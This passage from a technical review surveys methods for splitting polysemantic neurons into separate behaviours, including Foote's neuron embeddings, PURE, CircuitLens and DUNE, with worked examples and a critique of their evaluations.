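
This result is not evidence for neuron embeddings, because the clusters came from a different representation, though the same test would work equally well on neuron embeddings and on plain hidden states. A high score shows that a reader can tell the clusters apart, but the network may still treat them alike. A judge can succeed by matching a repeated word, and a method that splits one behaviour into two recognizable halves would also score well.

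In another test, Shabalin and Piotrowski showed the judge what activates the four other neurons most closely associated with a cluster, instead of the cluster's examples, and asked it to match these neurons to the cluster. For the k-means clusters, the judge was right 76.4% of the time. The clusters therefore correspond, to some extent, to differences in what else is active in the layer. The result is partly circular, since k-means built the clusters from those activations, but the clusters that the researchers built from transcoder features scored lower.

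Nobody appears to have replicated the GPT2-small results or reused the procedure. Foote presented it in 2024 at a workshop of ICML, a machine-learning conference, and ML Anthology, an online bibliography, lists no later paper by Foote. The most similar later work, by two other groups, seems to have developed separately, since neither group cites Foote. Bağcı and colleagues compute the same product to split neurons into parts. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) separates a neuron's behaviours by clustering fragments of a written explanation.

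### The distance threshold

Foote uses a cosine distance of 0.5, equivalent to an angle of 60 degrees, for every neuron. He does not explain this choice or report how changing it affects the clusters.

Clustering with a fixed threshold is sensitive to anything that all of a neuron's embeddings share. In the earlier worked example, including the bias as an extra entry reduced the cosine distance between two embeddings from 0.993 to 0.498, just below the threshold. The two behaviours would then merge into one cluster, although the neuron had not changed. Normalization choices that add or remove a constant vector can have the same effect, so the number of clusters depends partly on how the researcher wrote down the model's computation.

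Fixing the number of clusters instead also has a drawback. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) cluster text excerpts with a separate embedding model, using five clusters for every neuron. When they tested larger numbers, the best description of each neuron improved because the clusters isolated finer patterns, but the average description got worse because the extra clusters also broke up coherent ones. Bağcı and colleagues use HDBSCAN, an algorithm that infers the number of clusters from how densely the points are packed.

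Hierarchical clustering has an advantage here because the tree records every merge. A reader who finds two clusters too similar can check the height at which they merge and treat them as one. The threshold matters more when a program counts the clusters and nobody looks at the tree.

### The cut at 75% of the maximum

The activation cut-off excludes any behaviour that never takes the neuron above 70% of its maximum, however common that behaviour is. Taking the first 100 examples adds variety only among those above the cut-off. The cut-off also depends on a single extreme value, so one unusual passage in the larger dataset can raise a neuron's maximum and therefore the cut-off for all its other examples.

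Two studies suggest that the lower range of activations matters. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how well a judge could recognize a neuron's activating examples. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features with only the strongest examples, but noticeably worse with samples from the full range of activations. Kopf and colleagues likewise found that their descriptions worked about as well as usual on the top quarter of activations and less well on lower ones. Weak activations may be harder to describe because they mix more behaviours or because some of them are noise, but we can't tell which from these scores.

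The cut-off for counting a unit as active can change which method scores best. Bağcı and colleagues tested their subunits in a small Gemma model by checking whether a written explanation predicts when a unit is active. With a cut-off of 1% of a unit's maximum activation, some SAEs and transcoders scored higher than the subunits. At 25%, the subunits scored higher than every other method tested.

Kopf and colleagues rank text excerpts by the neuron's average activation and take one from each of 1,000 narrow bands within the top 1%, rather than setting a cutoff at a fraction of the maximum. This gives every neuron the same number of examples and limits the influence of any one extreme passage. However, the top 1% covers only a small part of a neuron's behaviour.

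### One token and one neuron at a time

Foote names two further limits. The method uses a single token per example, as already discussed. It also analyses one neuron at a time, so it misses features that emerge only from several neurons together, a limit Foote calls significant.

Shabalin and Piotrowski describe a possible case of this kind. They prompted Gemma 3 4B to translate the Russian word for "red". Three neurons in layer 22 fired on that word, but none of them represents only the colour red. One responds to "red" and "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to similar-sounding words such as "ted" and "teddy".

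A map of the first neuron's strongest examples has separate groups, including red, transparency, displaying, visibility, appearing and "redirect", so clustering them could produce a "red" group. But the researchers also trained a transcoder and found two features whose strongest activations were all on "red". For one feature, a combination of four neurons matched its output vector with a cosine similarity of 0.85, compared with 0.73 for the first neuron alone. For the other, the figures were 0.78 and 0.58. Shabalin and Piotrowski call this weak evidence and note that the two features fire together, so they may not mark separate clusters.

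If the model does represent red through such a combination, any one neuron's "red" cluster is only part of what the model uses. Foote suggests looking for clusters from different neurons that activate together. Correlating whole neurons would mix "red" with "transparent" and "redirect", while correlating clusters could pick out the shared behaviour.

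## Grouping inputs by the earlier units that drove the neuron

To cluster a neuron's strongest examples, a researcher needs a vector for each one. An obvious choice is the activations of all the neurons in the same layer on that example. O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023) used these vectors in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, a year before Foote's paper. They studied the image classifier Inception V3, a convolutional network. In such networks, "neuron" usually means a channel, a unit that applies the same weights at every position in the image and so produces a map of activations. The researchers averaged each map to a single number, so each image became a vector of 2,048 numbers, one for each neuron in the layer they studied, near the end of the network.

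For each neuron, the researchers took the 100 images with the highest activation. They used hierarchical clustering with a distance threshold to set the number of clusters, then formed the clusters with k-means. K-means starts with $k$ centre points, assigns every vector to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. The researchers discarded outliers and any cluster with fewer than five images. The average of each remaining cluster, scaled to length one, is its "concept vector", a direction that combines many neurons of the layer.

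Neuron 35 responds strongly to apples and to sports scenes, and three of the 100 images that activate it most mainly show nets. The procedure found all three groups, dropped the nets because there were too few, and produced one concept vector for apples and one for sports. Only 52 of the 100 images remained after outliers were removed, so the two concepts leave nearly half of the neuron's strongest examples unexplained. Neuron 1 responds to underwater images, which split into general underwater scenes and scuba divers at thresholds between about 14 and 17 and form a single cluster above 17.

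O'Mahony and colleagues tested the concepts from the first eight neurons on eight people. The participants always picked out the image that didn't belong, and they agreed with the proposed labels 97% of the time. They saw the images that lie furthest along each concept vector, so the test shows that the directions are coherent, but not that a neuron's activation depends on them.

### What a whole layer's activations include

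The activations of a whole layer represent the image, including much that is irrelevant to the neuron under study. Suppose three neurons in a layer detect plants on a horizon, aeroplanes and boats. A picture of an airfield gives the vector (5, 8, 0), and a picture of a shore gives (5, 0, 8). The first neuron detects the same thing in both, but the cosine similarity of the two vectors is only 25/89, or about 0.28, because the other two neurons have larger activations that differ between the pictures. Clustering these vectors would probably put the pictures in different groups.

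The example is modelled on a real neuron, described in *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024), that responds to vegetation on the horizon. Variation in unrelated objects, such as aeroplanes or boats, made the distances between its images too large. Averaging over the whole image adds to the problem, because the part that activates a neuron may be small.

Plain hidden states, which Foote uses as a baseline, also contain irrelevant information, but multiplying them by the neuron's weights reduces it. Activations from the neuron's own layer can't be corrected this way, because the other neurons in that layer are not inputs to the neuron, so it has no weights for them.

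### Attributing the activation to the previous layer

Dreyer and colleagues start from the hypothesis that a polysemantic neuron is a point where several circuits meet. A circuit is a part of the network that performs one task, and they assume that each meaning of the neuron has its own. PURE identifies a circuit only by its last step, that is, by how much each neuron in the previous layer contributed to the activation. If $h_i$ is the activation of earlier neuron $i$, and $a$ is the activation of the neuron under study, the contribution is

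$$R_i = h_i\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial h_i}.$$

This is the gradient times the activation. For a single linear step followed by a ReLU, $a = \mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot h + b)$, the gradient with respect to $h_i$ is $w_i$ if the pre-activation is positive and zero if it is negative. On any input that activates the neuron, therefore,

$$R_i = h_i w_i = e_i,$$

which is the neuron embedding. A smooth activation function $f$ would multiply every entry by the same number, $f'(z)$, and as long as that number is positive the cosine between two vectors stays the same.

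We can also take the gradient with respect to units more than one layer back, but the comparison then no longer uses the same weights for every input. Take a neuron that adds two intermediate units, $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$. On the input (2, 1), only the first unit is active, so the gradient is (2, −1) and the contributions are (4, −1). On (1, 3), only the second is active, so the gradient is (−1, 1) and the contributions are (−1, 3). The contributions add up to the neuron's activation in both cases (3 and 2), but the multipliers differ between the two inputs.

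PURE clusters the contribution vectors with k-means, which uses straight-line distance, whereas Foote uses angles. The difference matters when activations vary in strength. For example, the vectors (2, 0) and (8, 0) point in the same direction but are 6 apart, while (2, 0) and (0, 2) point in different directions but are only about 2.8 apart. K-means could group two weak examples that have different causes. Bağcı and colleagues avoid this by scaling each contribution vector to length one before clustering. The effect is probably modest in PURE because all the examples come from the top of the neuron's activation range.

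Each cluster's centre, or centroid, serves as a "virtual neuron". To classify a new image, PURE computes its contribution vector and assigns it to the nearest centroid. This extends the groups beyond the original 100 images, but PURE assigns every new image to a group, even if the image activates the neuron for a reason not found in the original 100.

### How PURE compared with clustering activations

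Dreyer and colleagues tested PURE on the penultimate layers of ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, image classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs. For each neuron, they split the 100 ImageNet images that activated it most strongly into 2 to 5 clusters. One neuron's images split into printed letters and orcas, and another's split into hairy dogs and mazes.

To score the clusters, they cropped each image to the part that activated the neuron and converted the crop to a vector with CLIP, a separate model trained to match images with text. A good clustering has small CLIP distances within clusters and large ones between them. In all three networks and for every $k$, PURE did better than the method of O'Mahony and colleagues, which clusters the activations of the neuron's whole layer. PURE did nearly as well as clustering the crops by their embeddings from DINOv2, another separate vision model.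 The researchers treated the DINOv2 clusters as an ideal visual separation. Across pairs of images, distances between PURE's vectors also correlated more strongly with CLIP distances than distances between activations did.

CLIP is independent of both methods, unlike the distances in Foote's comparison. But PURE differs from activation clustering both in using the previous layer and in multiplying by the gradient. Clustering the previous layer's plain activations would separate the two effects. Foote made that kind of comparison, but without an independent measure.

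Cropping may also explain part of the gap. CLIP and DINOv2 received only the relevant part of each image, while the activations came from the whole image. Clustering activations computed on the crops might have done better, because objects outside the crop could no longer affect them. CLIP is also an external standard of similarity, which can differ from what the neuron responds to. For one neuron that seems to respond to triangular shapes, CLIP separated dogs' ears from toy windmills.

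Dreyer and colleagues also used CLIP to estimate how common polysemantic neurons are. They split each neuron's crops into two groups according to their CLIP embeddings. For a few hundred of the 2,048 neurons in ResNet-50, the groups were much more uniform than the full set, which suggests two distinct meanings. This estimate doesn't depend on PURE's contribution vectors. By contrast, O'Mahony and colleagues found some polysemanticity in most of the neurons they analysed, but they studied a different network and counted milder cases.

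PURE sometimes fails when images of one class dominate a neuron's examples. This happened in ResNet-50 with neuron 614, which has many images of lacewing insects, and neuron 1055, which has many images of buckeye nuts. Images of the same class have very similar contribution vectors, so they form one tight group, and the resulting clusters did not match CLIP's. Clustering activations failed on the same two neurons. With only two clusters, k-means can put the common class in one and everything else in the other, even if the remaining images have little in common.

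### Listing the contributors in a language model

In a ResNet, each entry of a contribution vector corresponds to an earlier neuron. An entry of a transformer's hidden state is instead a coordinate of the residual stream, which many earlier units write to. A neuron embedding therefore shows which coordinates drove the neuron, but not which units produced their values.

Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, present a method called CircuitLens that lists the units. It works on transcoder features instead of neurons. A transcoder feature reads the residual stream with one vector, $u$, which plays the part of a neuron's input weights, and writes to the stream with another, $v$. If an earlier feature $j$ has activation $a_j$, it adds $a_jv_j$ to the stream, so its direct contribution to the later feature's weighted sum is

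$$c_j = a_j\,(v_j\cdot u).$$

This method splits the same total as a neuron embedding, but by source instead of by coordinate. Suppose features P and Q can each write (2, 0) to the stream, and a later feature reads the stream with $u = (3, 1)$. If P is active on one input and Q on another, the contributions by coordinate are (6, 0) for both inputs. The list of sources contains P for the first input and Q for the second, so only that list distinguishes them.

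CircuitLens also includes attention heads, the parts of an attention block that move information between tokens. It records which head contributed and how far back in the text the information came from. It makes the contributions additive by treating attention patterns, normalization and activation functions as constants for each input. The result shows what a head contributed to the feature, but not why the head attended to the token the information came from.

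The method then groups a feature's inputs in four steps:

1. Sample 100 inputs from the feature's whole range of activations, and list the significant contributors for each.
2. Remove any contributor that appears in too small a share of the inputs.
3. Compare every pair of lists by Jaccard similarity, the number of contributors they share divided by the number in either list.
4. Cluster the inputs with DBSCAN, an algorithm that builds clusters from densely packed points and leaves isolated points out.

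For example, the lists {P, Q, R} and {Q, R, S} share two of their four distinct contributors, so their Jaccard similarity is 0.5. Once a contribution is large enough to enter the list, its size no longer matters. This prevents a single large contributor from determining the grouping, which can happen with cosine similarity, but it also means that a contributor barely above the cut-off counts as much as the largest one.

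DBSCAN treats two points as neighbours if their distance is below a chosen radius. Points with enough neighbours form the core of a cluster, and clusters grow from neighbour to neighbour. The user must choose the radius in advance, but not the number of clusters. Golimblevskaia and colleagues report a radius of 0.7, although they name the related algorithm HDBSCAN in their appendix. If distance is one minus the Jaccard similarity, two inputs with ten contributors each are neighbours at this radius when they share at least five.

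The choice of radius can create or remove a distinction. One feature responds to colour words, mostly in descriptions of clothes and containers. Its inputs formed one cluster at a radius of 0.8, but at 0.7 they split into white clothes and green or black containers, with a grey mouse, a blue frock and white flowers as outliers. All the inputs share earlier features for colours and materials, and the researchers consider the single cluster the clearer interpretation.

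Common contributors can have the opposite effect and merge unrelated inputs. The researchers found several features that appear in the circuits for most inputs and are hard to interpret. The frequency filter keeps these features because it removes only rare contributors. If two inputs share three such features and each has three more that the other lacks, their similarity is 3/9, which makes them neighbours at a radius of 0.7.

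### The number of clusters by layer

Golimblevskaia and colleagues applied CircuitLens to transcoders for Gemma-2-2B, a language model with 26 layers. The average number of clusters per feature was 1.05 in layer 0, 4.5 in layer 7, 2.8 in layer 12 and 2.95 in layer 21. They interpret the figure for layer 7 as clear polysemanticity.

The figures are hard to read as counts of meanings. Layer 0 features have no earlier transcoder features to draw on, so only the layer's own attention heads can distinguish their inputs, and the layer's average would be close to one whether or not its features had several meanings. In later layers, the radius of 0.7 often splits a single meaning, as it did with the colour feature. Layer 12 also has the largest share of features for which the algorithm found only outliers.

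Some clusters do help explain otherwise puzzling activations. One feature in layer 21 often fires on common words such as "and", "our" and "the" in texts about anatomy. CircuitLens put these inputs in one cluster and found that the feature helps the model produce the name of a body part next. The earlier features that contributed to this cluster included ones for body parts and joint diseases. A second cluster for the same feature involves dashes. The contributing features provide evidence for these groups that the activating words alone do not.

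CircuitLens still needs external structure in the form of a dataset to supply the inputs and a language model to describe each cluster and merge the descriptions. WeightLens, a companion method that reads weights, needs neither. The researchers scored the descriptions partly by "clarity", which measures whether a language model can use a description to write texts that activate the feature. In layer 7, a version of CircuitLens that describes only inputs scored 0.64 with examples from 2.3 billion tokens of text. A method that shows the language model whole passages from the same data scored 0.48. With examples from 24 million tokens, CircuitLens scored 0.37.

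That last case used a smaller dataset and also sampled weaker activations, so either change could have contributed to the result. The gain over the other method also has two possible sources. CircuitLens clusters the passages and hides the words that did not contribute, and the hiding alone may make the passages easier to describe. The units on its lists belong to the transcoder, which only approximates the model, so a different transcoder could give different groups.

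### Whether different meanings arrive by different routes

PURE and CircuitLens both assume that each meaning of a neuron or feature comes from its own set of earlier units. Either method will merge two meanings that come from the same units, and will split a single meaning that comes from substantially different ones.

*Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for the second half. For pairs of image classes that rely on the same ResNet-50 neuron, Hesse and colleagues compared the average contributions from the previous layer. Almost all the pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.5 were far apart in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, so related classes seldom had very different contributions. But they define polysemanticity by a low cosine similarity, so a neuron that responds to two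 meanings through the same earlier units doesn't count as polysemantic.

However, different earlier units can activate a neuron for inputs that share a meaning. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) found that the image classifier InceptionV1 detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads in separate pathways over several layers. Later neurons combine the two pathways and respond to a dog head facing either way. Suppose such a neuron adds the outputs of one left-facing and one right-facing detector. Its contribution vectors could be (5, 0) for left-facing heads and (0, 5) for right-facing heads. These have a cosine similarity of zero, so clustering would separate them into two behaviours. This split reflects a real difference in the earlier layers, but the neuron's output doesn't show which way the head faces.

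Two meanings can also reach a neuron through the same earlier units. In the same network, Olah and colleagues found a neuron that detects cars, built from detectors for wheels and windows. The next layer has no dedicated car neuron, and the car signal spreads over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. A neuron one layer later could therefore receive signals for both cars and dogs through the same units.

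In a simple version of this case, the first two units of a layer respond to both cars and dogs, and the third responds only to dogs. A car gives the hidden state (3, 3, 0) and a dog gives (3, 3, 4). A later neuron with weights (1, 1, 0) has a pre-activation of 6 and a neuron embedding of (3, 3, 0) for both, so no clustering method could separate them by their embeddings. Clustering the plain hidden states might separate them, since their cosine similarity is about 0.73. The zero weight removes the third entry, which doesn't affect the neuron but distinguishes dogs from cars. A reader who looks at the images would call the neuron polysemantic, but its weighted inputs don't show this.

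Tracing the contributions back one more layer would reach the dedicated car detector and separate the two meanings. Dreyer and colleagues suggest clustering whole circuits in future work. But going further back worsens the other problem, that a single meaning can be split into several groups. If a neuron takes input from a general dog-head detector, tracing back one layer finds one route for dogs, while tracing back two layers finds separate routes for left-facing and right-facing dogs. The number of groups therefore depends partly on how far back the researcher traces.

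Studies of language models give indirect evidence on both halves of the assumption, because they compare whole tasks instead of the inputs to one neuron. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) compared how GPT-2 Medium works out which of two people receives a gift with how it gives the colour of an object it has read about. The two tasks shared 25 of the 32 most important attention heads, so largely the same heads handled names and colours. But the circuit for the gift task had essentially no heads in common with a circuit that other researchers had described for comparing numbers.

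*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports that a head used in several tasks often produces different outputs for each, and that unrelated tasks often use different heads. CircuitLens records a head and a distance in the text, but not the content that the head moved. If two meanings came through the same head from the same distance, CircuitLens could distinguish them only by the other contributors on the list.

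The result also depends on the size of the units. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that the circuits for six tasks in Llama-3.2-3B had 17 components in common, 14 of which were entire MLP blocks. Two tasks that depend on different features within a block will both include that block in their circuits. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but only a small fraction of the neurons recurred across examples of the same task. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reviews several studies of this kind and concludes that researchers should not assume either that components will be reused in a new setting or that they won't be. If the neurons that feed a single later neuron vary this much between similar examples, methods that compare individual contributors will split one behaviour into several more often than they will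 merge two behaviours into one.

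## Splitting a neuron into parts that add up to it

Clustering a neuron's inputs leaves the neuron unchanged. PURE's "virtual neurons", for example, only sort images into groups, so a researcher can't switch one off and see how the model behaves without it. This is possible with DUNE ("disentangling units with no error"), which Bağcı and colleagues designed to replace a unit with several subunits whose outputs add up to the unit's own.

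### From clusters to weights

The first of DUNE's four steps is to run a probing dataset through the model and keep the positions where the unit is most active. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token, so a position is one token. The samples are much larger than Foote's 100 examples. In the main experiment, Bağcı and colleagues drew two tokens from each ImageNet training image and, for each unit, kept the 400,000 tokens with the strongest activations, about one in six.

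The second step computes a contribution vector for each position,

$$c = W \odot q,$$

where $q$ holds the activations of the units in the previous layer and $W$ holds the unit's weights for them. This is the formula for a neuron embedding in different letters. DUNE then scales every vector to length one.

The third step clusters these vectors with HDBSCAN, which McInnes and Healy (2017) describe in *Accelerated Hierarchical Density Clustering* as an extension of DBSCAN that in effect tries every radius. As the radius shrinks, large clusters break into smaller ones, forming a tree. If a piece that breaks off has fewer points than a chosen minimum, HDBSCAN treats it as stray points and not as a new cluster. The standard version keeps the clusters that persist longest as the radius changes, while Bağcı and colleagues usually keep the finest ones, at the ends of the tree. Like DBSCAN, HDBSCAN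 leaves isolated points unclustered. DUNE averages the vectors in each cluster, giving more weight to those that clearly belong, and scales the result to length one. The resulting vector, $r^{(c)}$, represents cluster $c$.

HDBSCAN doesn't need the number of clusters in advance, but setting the minimum cluster size has much the same effect as setting that number. Bağcı and colleagues adjusted the minimum size, or the number of positions, until DUNE produced about as many subunits as the SAEs in the comparison had features. Under different settings, one layer of the same model averaged about 4, 8 or 11 subunits per unit, so the number of subunits is not a count of the unit's behaviours.

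The fourth step divides the unit's weights among $K$ subunits, one for each cluster. For each earlier unit $j$, DUNE looks for a set $S$ of subunits whose clusters depend on $j$ clearly more than the others do:

$$\rho\cdot\min_{c\in S}\left|r^{(c)}_j\right| \;>\; \max_{c\notin S}\left|r^{(c)}_j\right|.$$

The margin $\rho$ lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller margin requires a larger lead. DUNE divides the weight $W_j$ equally among the subunits in the smallest set that meets the condition. If no set meets it, each of the $K$ subunits gets $W_j/K$. DUNE divides the bias in proportion to each subunit's average share of the weights. It tries 20 values of $\rho$ for each unit and keeps the one that makes the subunits respond most selectively to their own clusters.

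### Four inputs and two subunits

Take a unit with weights (2, 2, 1) and a bias of −6. Its output is 32 for each of these four inputs:

| Input | Earlier activations $q$ | Contributions $W\odot q$ | Subunit 1 | Subunit 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (12, 3, 8) | (24, 6, 8) | 25 | 7 | 32 |
| B | (12, 4, 6) | (24, 8, 6) | 24 | 8 | 32 |
| C | (3, 12, 8) | (6, 24, 8) | 7 | 25 | 32 |
| D | (4, 12, 6) | (8, 24, 6) | 8 | 24 | 32 |

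The contribution vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.99 for A and B, and 0.52 for A and C. If the clustering groups A with B and C with D, the clusters' representatives are about (0.92, 0.27, 0.27) and (0.27, 0.92, 0.27).

With a margin of 0.5, the first weight goes to subunit 1 because half of 0.92 is more than 0.27, and the second goes to subunit 2 for the same reason. Neither cluster leads on the third weight, so the subunits share it. Subunit 1 has weights (2, 0, 0.5) and subunit 2 has weights (0, 2, 0.5), each with a bias of −3. With a margin of 0.25, a subunit would get a weight to itself only if its cluster's score were more than four times the other's. Neither cluster has such a score, so the subunits would be identical and both would output 16 on every input.

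The unit's weights matter less in this last step than in the earlier one, where they determine which inputs cluster together. Every cluster's score for earlier unit $j$ contains the same factor $W_j$, which cancels when the scores are compared. The margin rule therefore depends mostly on which cluster unit $j$ is most active in.

DUNE developed from a method by Hesse and colleagues that needs class labels. They take a channel of an image classifier that matters for two classes, such as digital clocks and cauliflowers, and use the average contributions for each class instead of DUNE's clusters. They make two new channels, each keeping all the original weights except those that clearly belong to the other class. Both channels contain the shared weights, so a third channel subtracts them once. In the worked example, the new channels would have weights (2, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 1), and the third would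 subtract (0, 0, 1).

In ResNet-50, Hesse and colleagues found that the two new channels averaged 114% and 125% of the original activation on images of their own class, and −21% and −9% on images of the other class. DUNE needs neither the labels nor the third channel, and it can split a unit into more than two parts.

### Which units DUNE splits

In the transformers that Bağcı and colleagues tested, the "neurons" they split are the outputs of the MLP's second weight matrix. In the vision transformer DINOv2-B/14, each MLP has 3,072 hidden neurons and 768 outputs, which the model adds to the residual stream. DUNE splits one of the 768 outputs, and $q$ contains the activations of the 3,072 hidden neurons. Foote's neurons are the hidden neurons, and their inputs are coordinates of the residual stream.

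The entries of DUNE's contribution vectors therefore correspond to neurons, which are easier to interpret than residual-stream coordinates. Gated models also pose no special difficulty, because each output of the second matrix has only one weight vector. However, these outputs are less likely than hidden neurons to have a single meaning. Arora and colleagues, for example, needed far fewer hidden neurons than MLP outputs in their circuits. Even if DUNE's subunits are more coherent than the original outputs, they may not be more coherent than hidden neurons.

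In principle, DUNE could split hidden neurons too. The subunits add up to the pre-activation, so the model would have to sum them before applying the activation function.

### What exact reconstruction proves

DUNE's subunits reproduce the original unit because multiplication distributes over addition:

$$\sum_c \left(w^{(c)}\cdot q + b^{(c)}\right) = W\cdot q + b.$$

This holds for any subunits whose weights add up to $W$ and whose biases add up to $b$. In the worked example, we could give one subunit the weights (0, 0, 1) with a bias of −2 and the other (2, 2, 0) with a bias of −4. They would output 6 and 26 on both A and C, and 4 and 28 on both B and D. The sum is still 32 for all four inputs, but this division groups A with C, which activate the unit for different reasons.

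Exact reconstruction is useful because putting DUNE's subunits into a model does not change the model's output, whereas putting in an SAE usually does. But a random division of the weights would be just as exact, so exactness is not evidence that the parts mean anything.

Research on splitting a whole network's weights into parts makes a similar distinction. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) point out that a neuron-by-neuron description of a network is perfectly accurate but still uses polysemantic parts. They therefore also require that each part be simple and that any one input need only a few parts. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) add the stricter requirement that removing any combination of the parts an input doesn't need should leave the model's output unchanged.

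Their results for a small language model show how different these requirements are. The original model had a prediction loss of 2.71. The loss was 2.72 with all the parts in place and 2.94 with only the parts that their method marked as needed for each token.

A similar test for DUNE would remove every subunit except the ones that seem relevant to an input, then check whether the model's final answer changed. In the worked example, removing subunit 2 on input A would lower the unit's output from 32 to 25. Bağcı and colleagues do not report such a test.

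Better performance after a split would not show that the parts are meaningful either. In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) split neurons in small networks but gave each part its own activation function, so the parts no longer added up to the original neuron. They then trained the split networks further. On one logic task, the unsplit network reached 78.7% accuracy with the same training. Splitting each neuron according to the task's logical clauses raised accuracy to 99.4%, and splitting at random raised it to 88.7%. Kong and colleagues attribute the gain from random splits to less interference between features.

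### Results on DINOv2

Bağcı and colleagues tested the subunits' coherence in two main ways. The C-Score measures whether the images that activate a unit most look alike to the model itself. For each of the top 100 images, they take the model's original representation, $v_i$, at the position where the unit's activation peaks. They then average the cosine similarity over all pairs:

$$\text{C-Score} = \frac{\sum_{i\neq j} a_i a_j \cos(v_i, v_j)}{\sum_{i\neq j} a_i a_j}.$$

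Here $a_i$ is the unit's activation on image $i$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, so stronger examples count for more.

SIM@1 measures how well a single concept predicts the unit's activation on images that weren't used to choose the concept. A separate image–text model estimates how strongly the concept is present in each image, and the score is the correlation between the activations predicted from these estimates and the real ones. The measure comes from *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024). Unlike the C-Score, it covers weak activations as well as strong ones.

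The table gives both scores as percentages for the last layer of DINOv2-B/14, with about eight subunits or SAE features per original unit. Accuracy measures how well the model classifies ImageNet images when the reconstructed activations replace the real ones.

| Units | C-Score | SIM@1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 36.2 | 10.49 | 84.3% |
| Archetypal SAE | 51.56 | 33.01 | 81.26% |
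| DUNE subunits | 64.85 | 34.09 | 84.29% |

The Archetypal SAE is a variant designed to find similar features each time it is trained. DUNE leads clearly on the C-Score but only narrowly on SIM@1, where its score had a standard deviation of 0.85 across samples of tokens. A correlation of 0.34 explains only about 12% of the variation in a unit's activation. Oikarinen and Weng got an average correlation of 0.38 for ResNet-50 neurons, using explanations that combine several concepts.

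DUNE had the highest C-Score in every other vision setting that Bağcı and colleagues tried, but it did not always have the highest SIM@1. With about four subunits per unit, DUNE scored 28.64 on SIM@1 and the Archetypal SAE scored 40.40. In ConvNeXtV2, a convolutional network, DUNE scored 18.53, barely above the original units' 18.2, and the best SAE scored 32.97.

### Testing the steps of the method

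Bağcı and colleagues tested which parts of DUNE matter by replacing some of its steps in four controls. One divided each unit's weights at random. Two others clustered raw activations and used the cluster centres as directions. The fourth kept DUNE's contribution vectors but clustered them with k-means.

| Variant | C-Score | SIM@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random division of weights | 35.71 | 13.42 |
| Raw activations, HDBSCAN | 80.08 | 25.68 |
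| Raw activations, k-means | 78.57 | 27.30 |
| Contribution vectors, k-means | 52.67 | 35.56 |
| DUNE (contribution vectors, HDBSCAN) | 64.85 | 34.09 |

The random subunits were about as incoherent as the original units, so having eight times as many units does not explain DUNE's scores. This is evidence that the clusters contain information about what activates a unit. But random division is an easy control to beat, because each random subunit gets hundreds of the 3,072 weights and so probably behaves like a smaller, noisy copy of the whole unit.

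The raw-activation variants have high C-Scores at least partly because they cluster in the same space that the score uses. They also lack the margin rule, so a cleaner test of the weights would cluster the hidden neurons' activations without multiplying them by $W$, then divide the weights exactly as DUNE does. Since the weights mostly cancel in the margin rule, any difference from DUNE would come almost entirely from the clustering.

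Replacing HDBSCAN with k-means lowered the C-Score but slightly raised SIM@1. For predicting activations, the choice of algorithm therefore seems less important than the choice of vectors. The exact margin also matters little over most of its range. In a version with about four subunits per unit, fixing $\rho$ anywhere from 0.05 to 0.95 gave C-Scores between 61.9 and 64.5. At 1.00, where any lead is enough for a cluster to win a weight, the score fell to 50.1, so subunits apparently need to share the weights that no cluster clearly dominates.

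### Repeating the split

SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting weights often find different features. Bağcı and colleagues ran each method three times on the same data and measured how closely the resulting vectors matched. DUNE's average similarity was 91.66%, compared with 86.85% for the Archetypal SAE and between 13% and 81% for the other SAEs.

These figures don't measure quite the same thing. The SAEs started from different random weights each time, while DUNE has no random start. Its runs differed only because the clustering software's numerical results vary slightly on a GPU, and even this changed some of the subunits. The test also used the same images throughout, so it doesn't show whether a different set would produce different subunits.

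### Removing objects from captions

Interventions are a more direct test because they change what the model does. Bağcı and colleagues tried to remove one object from an image caption written by the model LLaVA-OneVision while keeping the rest of the caption. For an image with a cake, they asked the model whether there was a cake and measured how much each subunit contributed to "Yes" over "No". They then suppressed the subunits that contributed most and asked for a new caption.

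The test covered 2,955 image-object pairs. With one setting, suppressing DUNE subunits removed the object from 54% of the captions and kept 67% of the other objects. The corresponding figures were 53% and 60% for a Matching Pursuit SAE, which selects its features one after another, and 55% and 41% for the original units. Splitting the units therefore allowed an object to be removed with less damage to the rest of the caption.

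However, this doesn't establish that a subunit represents "cake". The researchers chose the subunits separately for each image, so the same object could involve different subunits in different images. Smaller parts also allow finer selection, whether or not they represent anything. If every weight were its own subunit, a researcher could remove exactly the contributions that favoured "Yes" on one image, even if none of them represented a concept. A random division would show how much of the gain comes from finer selection, but Bağcı and colleagues used that control only for the coherence scores. A stronger test of meaning would be to choose the subunits for an object on some images and suppress the same ones on others.

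### Language models

Bağcı and colleagues also applied DUNE to two small language models, Gemma 3 270M and Qwen3 0.6B. One Gemma unit's written description was about mathematical limits, but the unit also fired on a passage about a chicken-and-waffles restaurant. DUNE split the unit into 24 subunits. The researchers described six of them, including one for sports statistics, one for copyright notices and one for wailing sounds.

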